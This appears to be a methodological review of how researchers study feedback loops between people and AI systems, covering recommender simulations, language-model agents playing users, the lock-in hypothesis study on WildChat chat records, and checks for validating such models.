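The recommender has made Maya less like Tom and more like Lena. With pairs like Maya and Lena, Chaney and colleagues found that every recommender except the random one made people more alike than the ideal would. With pairs like Maya and Tom, two of the main recommenders made people less alike than the ideal would. Both measures are reasonable, but they measure different things. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random and again found more similarity than under the ideal. That result doesn't depend on the disputed line of code, so it is safer to cite.

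Meeting experimental standards would make simulations easier to compare, but it wouldn't make programmed users behave like people. Defenders of simulation reply that it can be useful without forecasting anything. Winecoff and colleagues themselves give the example of Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation, which resembles no real city but shows that a simple preference about neighbours is enough to produce separate neighbourhoods. They contrast it with a working scale model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to test a proposed dam. It was meant to predict what would happen in the real bay, so the engineers had to calibrate it with measurements taken there.

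Ekstrand (2021), in *Multiversal Simulacra*, describes simulation as a way to study many possible worlds when we don't know which one we live in. If a result holds in every plausible world, the uncertainty matters less. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, call their simulation of the market for AI benchmarks a "hypothesis generator rather than a predictor". Mauro and colleagues offer their results as conjectures for others to test on real platforms. Princeton CITP's *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation* argues that experiments on platforms also have severe limits, because they capture a single moment and leave out feedback loops.

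This defence is sound for claims about mechanisms. The users in the study by Chaney and colleagues become more alike even though their tastes never change, which proves that homogenisation doesn't require changing tastes. No data from real users could overturn that, but the simulation can't show whether the same mechanism is at work on a particular platform, or how strongly.

Published results about what an algorithm could do can easily be mistaken for forecasts. Weng and colleagues report that the most accurate algorithm leaves people 15% to 21% more segregated than they actually are. That figure comes from runs in which residents follow the app's recommendation on every food trip for three years. It estimates the algorithm's effect if it had complete control over where people eat, and shouldn't be used as a forecast for any of the four cities.

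### Checks before trusting a result

The zero-adoption run can also expose errors in the program. When nobody follows recommendations, all eight recommenders should give the same results apart from random variation. If they don't, the recommender is affecting users in a way the researcher didn't intend.

Repeated runs show how much the results vary by chance. In the Boston table, the 95% interval for the most accurate algorithm's segregation score is 0.353 plus or minus 0.001. The interval is narrow because only the random draws differ between runs, while the residents, their schedules and the choice rule stay the same. More runs would narrow it further but would not correct an error in the choice rule.

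Researchers should therefore change the rule too. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) provides some simple alternatives. One user always takes the first item, another picks at random from the list, and a third favours items near the top. A fourth seeks or avoids items with a certain attribute, to a degree the researcher can set. If a conclusion holds for all four, it probably doesn't depend on fine details of how people choose.

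Changing part of a rule can also show which mechanism produces a result. Weng and colleagues tested an adjustment that moves less popular venues up the list. It cut the number of unvisited venues in Boston by more than half and modestly reduced accuracy. But the adjustment also changed the venues' scores, which made residents spread their choices more evenly over the list. The researchers therefore ran a version with the new order but the original chance of choosing each position. With both algorithms they tested, this version reduced the number of unvisited venues at least as much as the full adjustment, so the new order was enough to produce the benefit.

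A parameter sweep repeats the simulation across a range of settings. Testing only the extremes can mislead. In the 2025 Amazon simulation, the recommender NeuMF made total purchases more concentrated at moderate adoption rates, but at full adoption concentration was about the same as with no adoption. Comparing only those two extremes would have missed the effect. In the Boston simulation, Weng and colleagues varied both the adoption rate and the limit on visits, and the four algorithms' ranking by segregation stayed the same throughout. Testing every combination of settings is seldom practical, since five settings with five values each give 3,125 combinations. Researchers can vary one setting at a time and then try some random combinations to look for settings that interact.

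The last check is to compare the simulation with data not used to build it. Field experiments are one source, but their results so far conflict. According to Barlacchi and colleagues, an experiment on a shopping site found the diversity paradox, in which individuals buy a broader range of products while overall sales become more concentrated. Weng and colleagues cite an experiment on Spotify that found the reverse. The shopping simulations therefore have some outside support, but the Last.fm result that recommendations broaden individual listening needs more evidence before anyone applies it to a real music service.

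Researchers can also test the model against the original Amazon data, which include what people really bought during the 24 simulated months, when Amazon was making its own recommendations. If the choice rule and recommenders are realistic, some adoption rate should roughly reproduce how even those purchases were, how concentrated total demand was, and how both changed over time. If no rate does, the researcher needs to change the model before using it to study what would happen without recommendations.

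## Simulations in which language models play the users

Researchers can have a language model play the user. They describe a person in words, show the model what that person would see, and ask it what the person would do next. Unlike a programmed user, which picks items by a formula, a language model can read a post or argue with a chatbot.

### The five parts

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone who talks to a companion chatbot every week for six months comes to depend on it. A simulation of this needs five parts.

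1. A persona, which is a text describing the simulated person, such as a 34-year-old nurse who has just moved to a new city. Researchers often take the details from survey answers.
2. A memory. The model retains nothing between calls, so the program saves past sessions, or summaries of them, and adds them to the next prompt.
3. A setting, which is the conversation or feed that the simulated person responds to.
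4. A rule for how the person changes. This can be a formula, such as one that raises dependence by a point after each comforting session. The researcher can also leave the change to the model, which reads the memory and acts accordingly.
5. A measure, which can be a questionnaire that the simulated person answers or a second model that scores the transcript.

The rule for how the simulated users change largely determines the long-run result. A researcher who writes this rule as a formula chooses the strength of the feedback. If the language model generates the changes instead, the strength depends on what the model learned about people in training and is unknown until someone measures it.

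### What language models add, and what they hide

When a language model plays the user, the wording of a post or reply can affect what happens next. Researchers can also test situations that would be wrong to impose on people. For example, Mehta and colleagues considered it unethical to randomly vary a chatbot's replies to people with delusions, but doing this with simulated people harms nobody. According to Mitchell and colleagues, simulations can also explore risks not yet visible in real data, but only if something similar appears in the model's training data.

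The main drawback is that the assumptions about behaviour are no longer written down. Anyone can read the choice rule in the Amazon simulation and object to it, but a language model's choice rule is spread over billions of parameters. The direction of its errors also varies between simulations. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, reports that simulated social media users often drift towards consensus because developers have trained the underlying models to be agreeable. In other simulations, the users split into hostile camps that hardly interact.

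### Three ways to promote news

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) ran 13,835 simulated users through 20 steps of a Twitter-like feed. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played all of them. Each user had an age, gender and level of education. At each step, the user received 40 real posts and its own history from up to five recent steps, and could like, comment, repost or follow. The researchers randomly assigned each user to an ordinary feed or to one with extra posts from reliable news outlets.

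| Feed | News actions per step | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Two added, under a celebrity's name | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Four added | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Putting news near the top had by far the largest effect, but this may be an artefact of how language models process long text. In the ordinary feed, 70% of actions went to the first three posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas the model receives all 40 posts as one long text. Language models are known to treat parts of a long text differently depending on their position, so Li, Wertz and colleagues advise caution about the size of the effect. A researcher could separate the effect of a post's place in the feed from that of its place in the prompt by shuffling the posts in the prompt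 and stating each one's place in the feed.

The program drew every feed without regard to what the agent had liked or followed, so the 20 steps don't count as 20 passes through a feedback loop. An agent's choices affected its later behaviour only through memory, and by step 20 it had forgotten the first 14 steps. The study compares responses to different feeds, but doesn't show how a recommender and its users would change each other.

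### A person as a trust formula

The simulated people can also be much simpler than the AI system. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a chatbot's claim returns to it through other people. If three people repeat a claim that began with one measurement, a model may treat the repeats as confirmation, even though there is still only one piece of evidence.

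The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to use written reports to judge yes-or-no questions, such as whether a valve is open. In ordinary training, the models learned from the correct probabilities. The new method also penalised a model for changing its answer when a report only repeated an earlier report.

In the feedback test, let p be the model's probability of "yes". Its confidence is c = |2p − 1|, which is 0 at 50% and 1 at complete certainty. The simulated people then follow two rules:

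new trust = 0.6 · old trust + 0.4 · c

number of repeats = 1 + (3 · new trust · c, rounded down, but at most 2)

If the model is 95% sure, c is 0.9. When trust starts at 0.2, it rises to 0.48, and the model's claim comes back twice. When trust starts at 0.8, it rises to 0.84, and the claim comes back three times. The researchers ran 64 cases from each starting level, for a total of 128 trajectories per trained model. Each trajectory lasted three rounds with no new evidence, so the model's answer should not have changed.

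The table shows how far it moved, measured in natural log odds and averaged over three training runs. The last two columns show where a shift of that size towards "yes" would take a model that began at 50%.

| Model | Shift, ordinary training | Shift, new method | From 50%, ordinary | From 50%, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.33 | 0.38 | 79% | 59% |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.10 | 0.10 | 75% | 52% |

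The new method clearly makes these models less sensitive to repetition. But the result is not evidence about real people, because the formula specifies everything the simulated people do. Their trust depends on how confident the model is, not on whether it was right. They always repeat the claim at least once, and none of them expresses doubt. The reports also state when someone has only read an earlier report, which real people seldom do when passing on a rumour.

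The trust formula may not matter much when comparing the two training methods. With Qwen3-4B, the new method reduced repeats by only 18%, from 5.4 to 4.5 per trajectory, but reduced the shift by 71%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from a weaker reaction to each repeat, and a different formula might favour the same method. How much the method would help in real use depends on what people pass on and whether they say where they got it, which Huang and colleagues accept requires studies with human participants.

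### How researchers have checked these simulations

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact. Fifteen used only subjective validation, such as asking whether the behaviour looked believable, and another seven relied mainly on such judgments. The judges were the researchers, paid online workers or other language models. Roughly half of the 35 studies included some objective comparison with outside data, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress.

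Their standard is operational validity, meaning that a simulation's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. By this standard, many studies checked the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to test a ranking algorithm, the researcher needs to know whether agents share, follow and ignore posts as people do. It matters little whether the posts read like real ones.

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) describes the related mistake of treating each agent's believable behavior as validation of the whole simulation. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) tests agents more strictly by comparing their comments with what the real users wrote. Passing this test would show only that an agent can imitate single comments. Small errors in each comment could still add up when thousands of agents respond to one another.

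The review's earlier version, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that most studies relied on a single run and that none did an adequate sensitivity analysis. It attributes this partly to cost. However, the published review's example, with 100 agents and 100,000 short calls to a cheap model, costs about $5 at June 2025 prices, so 30 runs would cost about $150. Simulations with long feeds or better models cost far more.

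Defenders of the method don't claim that it already works for everything. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), published at about the same time as the first version of the review, argues that simulations could eventually produce data that researchers can use as if they had come from human participants. Li, Wertz and colleagues make the more modest claim that simulations can narrow down a list of ideas before an expensive trial. Larooij and Törnberg haven't given up on the method either. They built their own simulated platform for *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025).

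Another defence of these simulations is that all research methods are sensitive to the researcher's choices. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, reply that other fields have developed routine checks for this, and that simulations need their own. They would require little checking for a study that only suggests hypotheses, more for one that explains a mechanism, and the most for one that recommends a policy. This seems right, but even screening ideas carries some risk. In the news simulation, the idea that ranked first was also the most likely to have benefited from how the model processes its prompt.

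### Comparing simulated and real people

Average answers are the easiest thing for simulated users to match. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) cites an earlier study in which simulated Americans gave roughly the right average answers about political parties, but the simulated members of each party were more partisan than real ones. For example, suppose half of a sample rates a party at 70 out of 100 and the other half rates it at 30. If the simulated halves give 90 and 10, the average is still 50, but the gap between the halves doubles.

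Simulated answers also tend to vary too little within a group. This matters for feedback loops because the long-run harm may fall on a few people. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a small group of users came to like the chatbot less but grew sadder to part from it. A simulation with a thousand agents who all react like the average user would not reproduce this group. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends that researchers state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, which would include how much the agents vary.

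Li, Wertz and colleagues compared their agents' responses to treatment with those of people in a YouTube field experiment that put more news in recommendations. They measured the response by dividing the rise in news's share of engagement by the rise in its share of the feed, both in percentage points.

| | Extra news in feed | Extra news in engagement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on YouTube | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
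| Agents, two posts added | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Agents, four posts added | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

The apparently close match is easy to achieve. An agent that picked posts at random would score 1, because news's share of its actions would rise exactly as much as news's share of the feed. The agents with four added posts scored closer to 1 than to the human result. The two studies also measured different behaviour, since the YouTube figures count videos watched and the agents' figures count likes, comments, reposts and follows. There was no human comparison for the celebrity names or the top positions.

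Other comparisons have found agents too easily influenced. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit that reproduced the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike sways later users, but the effect was stronger among agents than among people. They also warn of data leakage. A model trained on descriptions of the herd effect may simply repeat what it learned, so matching a published finding is weak evidence that a simulation is realistic. A fairer test is to publish the simulation's prediction first and then run the experiment on people.

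Evidence about change over time is the scarcest. HiSim, a Twitter simulation in the review, compared its agents' attitudes with those of real users, partly by dynamic time warping. This technique stretches or compresses one curve in time to fit another, so agents can score well even if their opinions change much too fast. The speed of change is one of the main things a simulation of feedback loops has to get right. No one seems to have compared people with simulated copies of themselves over weeks of chatbot use.

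Such a test could start from the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The simulation would have to reproduce how the relationship-seeking chatbot became less appealing over time while participants grew sadder at parting from it, as well as how these responses differed between people. The model playing the participants would need training data that ended before the results came out.

### Why matching a survey doesn't validate a trajectory

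Michailidis and colleagues tested whether agents that answer a survey correctly also form realistic networks. They built 500 personas from a 2020 survey of American voters. Each persona included the person's background, interests and general ideology, along with their party, their vote, and the groups and politicians they loved or hated. The agents first answered questions about the parties, then spent 5,000 steps reposting and deciding whom to follow. The researchers removed the partisan statements one kind at a time and ran each version ten times.

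They measured hostility by how much more warmly agents rated their own party than the other, and compared the result with the original survey. One of their benchmarks for the network was a study of US legislators on Twitter, in which 21.5% of ties crossed party lines.

| Removed from the persona | Gap in warmth | Ties across parties |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points too large | Almost none |
| Loves and hates | Matches the survey | Almost none |
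| Loves, hates and party | Too small | Near the benchmark for Republican agents only |
| Loves, hates, party and vote | Too small | Near the benchmark for Democratic agents too |

A researcher who checked only the warmth ratings would choose the second version, even though its network is still almost completely segregated. The versions with more realistic networks don't match the survey. The survey therefore couldn't have shown which persona is correct. This comparison doesn't show that either, because legislators aren't ordinary users and are only a rough benchmark.

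Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience. Survey respondents give an opinion on every topic, including ones they rarely think about. Each answer then becomes an instruction in the persona, which the model processes before every decision. Someone who dislikes the gun lobby may not think of it once while scrolling, but the agent is given that opinion again at each step. When the researchers added "You love soccer" to half the personas and "You hate soccer" to the rest, political segregation stayed the same. As they removed the political statements, the agents began to divide over soccer as well, though less sharply.

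Simulated users could match real users on every survey question and still differ in feedback strength. Suppose both groups start with identical answers, and a chatbot raises dependence by one point in each group in the first week. If real users carry half of each change into the next week and simulated users carry nine tenths, dependence eventually rises by 2 points among real users and 10 among simulated users. To detect the difference, the researcher has to compare the groups at several later dates.

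### Drift, wording and model versions

Most simulations of chatbot users cover only a few sessions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that over longer periods the number of possible paths multiplies and models generate unrealistic events. It is also hard to get a model to keep a persona consistent while letting the person's life change in ordinary ways. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that a long conversation alone can lead a model to give delusional replies. When a model plays the user, researchers could mistake such replies for a simulated person losing touch with reality.

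A control run can reveal some of this drift. Suppose a simulated user's loneliness score rises from 40 to 52 over 30 sessions with a flattering chatbot. If it also rises from 40 to 50 with a neutral one, flattery accounts for at most 2 of the 12 points. The neutral chatbot might cause some of the other 10, so the researcher should also run sessions in which the simulated user only writes a diary. Subtracting the drift works only if it is about the same in every run.

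Some researchers avoid drift by keeping the agents' opinions constant. In the echo-chamber simulation in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation interact for 15 rounds. Researchers can use this design to study who talks to whom, but not whether those conversations change opinions.

The wording of a persona can affect the results more than the subject of the study does. Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The persona always described a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with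 DeepSeek V3.2. Each condition had 30 runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

A team that tested only DeepSeek V3.2 would have concluded that format doesn't matter. Other choices mattered less in these tests; the format of the agents' memory, for instance, had only small effects on cooperation. But researchers can't tell beforehand which choices will have little effect, and they can't assume that a result will hold for the next version of a model.

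Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to a simulation that should affect its outcome from those that should not. In their echo-chamber simulation, like-minded agents interacted more when the researchers began with a network of slightly more like-minded neighbours. This dependence on the starting network may be a real feature of social networks, and it limits where a conclusion applies. But if replacing a paragraph of the prompt with bullet points reverses the conclusion, the researcher has learned about the model rather than about people.

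### When similar models play both sides

Simulations of long chatbot use often have the same model, or two closely related ones, play both the user and the assistant. The two may then find the same arguments convincing and miss the same mistakes. Suppose real people accept 50% of an assistant's doubtful claims, but a simulated user accepts 80% because it would have made those claims itself. If each accepted claim prompts one more, the feedback strength is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the simulation eventually produces 2.5 times as many doubtful claims as conversations with real people would. The error could go the other way if the simulated user recognises the assistant's usual flattery more easily than a person would.

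Using a third copy of the model as the judge makes the problem worse. Larooij and Törnberg cite evidence that language models favour their own output, so the judge may rate a conversation as realistic because it resembles the judge's own writing.

Researchers can test whether beliefs spiral because the same model plays both user and assistant by combining models from different companies. Three models give nine pairings of user and assistant, three of which use the same model twice. If beliefs spiral mainly in those three, the match between the models is the likely cause. If they spiral in all nine, the match is a less likely cause, but the models could still share errors because companies train them on much of the same text. Researchers therefore also need some real conversations, judged by people rather than by a model, to find out how often users accept what the assistant tells them.

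## Fitting a model to data and checking its forecasts

Researchers can measure how people and the system respond in an experiment and put those measurements into a model. They can then compare the model's forecast with data from a later period that they did not use to build the model.

### From measured responses to a forecast

Suppose the video service improves its search page for a random half of its users and trains a separate model on each half's data. The new page adds 1 minute of weekly viewing at the first pass. Researchers multiply the machine's response by the person's response to estimate a feedback strength of 0.9, with a plausible range from 0.85 to 0.95. They use the straight-line model to turn this range into a forecast and write it down in advance.

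| Feedback strength | Gain after 12 passes (minutes) | Long-run gain (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 9.2 | 20 |

If the measured gain after 12 weekly passes is only 3 minutes, the forecast has failed. Viewers may have tired of the extra videos, or the estimate of one of the two responses may have been wrong. If the gain is instead 7.0 minutes, give or take 0.3, the forecast has passed, and the result narrows the feedback strength to between about 0.885 and 0.904 and the long-run gain to between 8.7 and 10.4 minutes. But the researchers have now used week 12 for fitting, so they need data from later weeks for their next test.

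The test period should always come after the fitting period. If researchers leave out week 6 and fit the model to the weeks on either side, almost any smooth curve will get week 6 right. Forecasting one week ahead is also too easy. Between weeks 12 and 13 the expected gain rises only from 7.2 to 7.5 minutes, so repeating the previous week's figure would give a nearly correct forecast. A study should report how much more accurate the model is than a simple rule like that.

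Few studies of feedback loops fit a model to data and check its forecasts. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, gaps in platforms' records have limited researchers to using data to validate theoretical models. With chatbots, a single experiment can measure how the person and the AI respond to each other. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes a multi-turn experiment on controversial topics that tracked changes in both the person's stance and the chatbot's. Researchers could use results like these in a model of a conversation, but not in a model of retraining.

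### Why a good fit is not enough

Now suppose the study lasts only three passes. With a one-pass effect of 1 minute, a feedback strength of 0.9 gives a gain of 2.71 minutes and a strength of 0.95 gives 2.85. If the study can measure the gain only to within 0.2 minutes, both strengths fit the data, even though the long-run gain is 10 minutes at 0.9 and 20 minutes at 0.95.

As a rule of thumb, the percentage error in the long-run effect is the error in b divided by 1 − b, so researchers have to measure b more precisely when the loop is stronger. An error of 0.01 in b changes the long-run effect by about 2% when b is 0.5, 10% when it is 0.9, and 20% when it is 0.95.

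A model can also fit well for the wrong reason. Suppose the gain in the first three weeks is 1, 1.9 and 2.71 minutes. Retraining with a feedback strength of 0.9 would produce these figures, but so would viewers gradually getting used to the new search page without retraining. Both explanations give the same forecast for every later week, so waiting won't show which is right. The service could find out by pausing retraining after week 3.

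| Gain in minutes | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining causes the growth | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Viewers' habits cause the growth | 2.71 | 3.44 | 4.10 | 4.69 |

More data don't solve this problem, and they can make a small improvement in fit look decisive. Mehta and colleagues modeled delusional chats with and without the chatbot's influence on the user. Including that influence raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 1,494, which is overwhelming evidence for a model with three extra parameters. But that increase is summed over about 181,000 user messages. On average, the model with chatbot influence gave each message's actual label a probability only about 0.8% higher. The researchers also compared the models on the same conversations used to fit them. A harder test would be to fit both models to 18 of the 19 people and forecast the remaining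 person's messages.

### The lock-in study's mathematical model

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu, He and colleagues, combines a mathematical model, simulations with language models and an analysis of real chat records. The hypothesis is that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority and then learn them again, until a population settles on false beliefs that are hard to change.

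In the mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number from repeated measurements with random errors. At each step, people combine their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines everyone's estimates. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value.

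Everyone treats what they hear as new evidence, even when it is partly an echo of what they said earlier. If the AI's confidence rises by one unit, each person's rises by λ₂, and each person then adds λ₁λ₂ to the AI's. The feedback strength of the round trip is therefore

b = (N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂

When b is below 1, the echoes fade and the estimates approach the truth. When b is above 1, confidence from echoes grows exponentially, while confidence from real measurements grows only in proportion to their number. New measurements soon have almost no effect, so the estimates stop changing and keep their early errors. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1.

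The theorem implies that the frozen estimate is wrong, but not by how much. If 100 people's measurements are typically off by 10, and the group freezes at the average of the first ones, it will typically be off by about 1. (The paper states the theorem for people's private estimates, which would reach the truth anyway. The proof is about the combined ones.)

Lock-in also depends on how λ₁ changes as the number of users grows. Suppose λ₂ is 0.5 and there are 100 people. If λ₁ is 0.1, b is 5 and the group locks in. If the AI instead treats all 100 people as a single voice, λ₁ is 0.01, b is 0.5, and the group finds the truth. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. They assumed values for λ₁ and λ₂ rather than estimating them from data.

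There is some evidence that language models double-count repeated reports. Huang and colleagues tested whether their two small models could distinguish a repeated report from a new observation when the prompt labelled each one. After ordinary training, the models' answers differed between the two cases by, on average, only 3% to 7% of the amount that Bayes' rule requires. After the new training, this rose to about 78%. However, these models read the reports in a prompt, whereas lock-in is supposed to happen through training on what people say.

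### One hundred agents and an adviser

For the simulations, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people and the authority they consulted. The agents began with opinions from Reddit posts on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the agents asked the authority for its view and then updated their own. The authority based its view on the agents' opinions. GPT-4.1 placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

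Opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. On one topic, the agents began in two camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them held similar opinions. Qiu and colleagues report that the result held across eight runs.

The prompts may have contributed to this result. They described the authority to the agents as an expert, specified how much to trust it, and required the agents to take an unambiguous stance. The authority had to choose one of the existing opinions, so it could spread a common view but not introduce a new one. The agents also received no outside evidence. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include such evidence, since a belief is locked in only if it resists evidence.

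Convergence doesn't show that the feedback loop caused it, either. If 100 agents all trust one adviser, they will tend to agree with it even if their views never influence it. Researchers can measure what the loop adds by comparing runs in which the adviser responds to the agents with runs in which its view stays fixed.

### Chat records around version changes

The real data came from WildChat, a set of conversations from a site that offered free access to GPT models. Qiu and colleagues used records from 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that appeared to come from automated use. Language models then listed the concepts in the remaining conversations and picked out the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. The researchers also arranged all the concepts in a tree, with similar ones on nearby branches.

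Their main measure, lineage diversity, uses the smallest branch that contains both members of a pair of concepts. Let T be the number of concepts in the tree and S the number on that branch:

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/S over random pairs) / log T

Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If every pair has only the whole tree in common, T/S is 1 and diversity is 1. If every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts, T/S is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5. The measure is very sensitive to repetition because it averages T/S before taking the logarithm. If 99% of pairs are unrelated but 1% are identical, the average T/S is about 10,000 and diversity falls to 0.33. A little leftover automated traffic could therefore have a large effect. Qiu and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures, which helps guard against this.

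They first tested whether diversity falls over time. For the value-related concepts, it fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

They then tested whether the trend turned downward when the site switched to a new model version. This method, called a regression kink design, fits one curve before the switch and another after it, then tests for a sudden change in slope. If diversity was falling by 0.001 a week before the switch and by 0.004 afterwards, the kink, or change in slope, is 0.003. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downward at all three switches they could test. For the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, the result depended on the measure. Only two of six versions of the analysis showed a significant fall, and one showed a rise that was just short of significance.

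Another analysis followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for user identity. Diversity was lower after more version changes in all six variants of this analysis, but the result was statistically significant in only two. The p-value for the main measure was 0.07.

Most influences on people's messages change smoothly, so a sudden kink is some evidence that the new version mattered. But a popular post that sends new users to the site in the same week could also produce one. Qiu and colleagues say they haven't ruled out all such causes, don't know why the drops occurred, and consider their evidence preliminary.

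Even if the new versions did narrow what people wrote, that would show influence in only one direction, from models to people. A new version differs from the old one in many ways that could affect what people write. If it answers more questions at the first attempt, for example, people may raise fewer topics in follow-up messages. To establish a feedback loop through training, researchers would have to show that the new version narrowed people's messages because it had learned from earlier users. The records contain no information about the training data, and they cover at most two version changes for each model family.

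### Whether the three parts test the same claim

| Part | What represents lock-in | How the AI learns from people |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model | Estimates never reach the truth | It adds their stated confidence to its own |
| Simulation | Opinions gather near one end of a scale | It reads their opinions in a prompt |
| Chat records | Messages cover a narrower range of concepts | Training on their data, which the study assumes |

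Evidence for one of these three claims doesn't establish the others. Most of the simulated topics have no agreed right answer, so the agents' convergence can't show that they settled on something false. The chat records show what people wrote about, which may differ from what they believed, since someone can ask about abortion every day without changing their mind.

The mathematical model also predicts falling diversity whether or not a group locks in. People's estimates become more alike in both cases, because everyone approaches the truth when b is below 1 and a wrong value when b is above 1. A fall in diversity therefore can't show which side of the threshold a population is on. Qiu and colleagues treat it as an early indicator of lock-in and accept that it is a weaker condition.

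### Later evidence from chat records

Qiu and colleagues describe WildChat as free of self-selection bias, and their argument holds only if it resembles the use of GPT models in general. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with the records of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users looked most like Copilot's heaviest users, and much of WildChat's traffic seemed to come from programs. In the Copilot data, changes in the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individuals, mainly because people who joined later already behaved differently when they started.

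An influx of new users could make average diversity fall without narrowing anyone's interests. If existing users each raise ten topics a month and new users raise four, the average drops to seven once half the users are new. Analyzing individual users guards against this, but the lock-in study's evidence is weakest in that analysis. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's less active users explored a wider range of tasks and topics over time. Anyone using WildChat must identify people by internet address, though, so some of these "users" may be several people.

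Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their last few prompts to GPT-3.5 were worded much alike, but their first few to GPT-4 were worded differently from those. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploration. But the users may have swapped one fixed habit for another, since the study compared new prompts with old ones and did not separately measure how varied the new ones were. It also measured only the wording of requests, not their subject. The study does little to contradict the lock-in result, but it suggests that habit could also explain narrowing within individuals, since people's wording settled within their first three to five conversations and habits can form without any retraining.

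### Making a combined study stronger

The lock-in study could become a much stronger test if researchers estimated the two weights, λ₁ and λ₂, and used them to forecast what happens at the next version change. An experiment could measure λ₂ by how far people's views move towards a chatbot's. A developer could measure λ₁ by training a model on people's statements and seeing how far its answers move.

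The forecast should come with a range. Suppose the best estimate of b is 0.8, but each weight could be half or twice its estimated value. Then b could be anywhere from 0.2 to 3.2, which is too wide a range to tell whether lock-in will happen. Reporting this uncertainty would be more useful than giving a single forecast based on 0.8.

Researchers should also state in advance which measure will decide the question. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026), a study of lock-in within conversations, withdrew an early positive finding because a measure chosen afterwards had been mistaken for the pre-registered one, which had shown no effect. Forecasting the size of an effect is also a stricter test than forecasting its direction. The rule-finding experiment by Batista and Griffiths, for instance, confirmed a direction that many other models would also have predicted.

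Researchers need to test rival explanations on the same data. If new users caused the narrowing in WildChat, it should disappear when researchers follow the same people over time. If habits caused it, it should depend on how long each person has used the chatbot, regardless of when the new version came out. If the new version caused it, it should begin when each person receives that version. A developer could test this by giving a random half of users the new version a few months later than the rest.

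Testing whether training on users' data matters would take another experiment, in which the developer trains two versions that differ only in whether they learned from recent conversations and assigns people to them at random. The lock-in hypothesis predicts that people's messages will narrow more with the version that learned from those conversations. If the new version's other features are responsible, messages should narrow equally in both groups.

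Lock-in means that a belief has become hard to reverse, so testing for it also requires trying to reverse the belief. Researchers could remove the chatbot's influence or present strong contrary evidence, then see whether the earlier variety of views returns. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* withdrew a claim that conversations had two stable states because it had not run the test in the reverse direction.

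### A checklist for published claims

1. Which route did the study close? Look for data on the system's outputs, people's responses and the update that followed. If one is missing, the study assumed that part of the loop.
2. How many passes did it observe? Count turns of the loop that the claim is about. A year of chat records may contain thousands of messages per person but only two new model versions.
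3. What was the comparison? A randomly chosen group with a different system is usually the best. A comparison with last year also includes everything else that changed.
4. Which assumption carries the result past the data? It may be a constant feedback strength, a fixed level of trust or a rule for how simulated people choose. Change it within plausible limits and see whether the conclusion survives.
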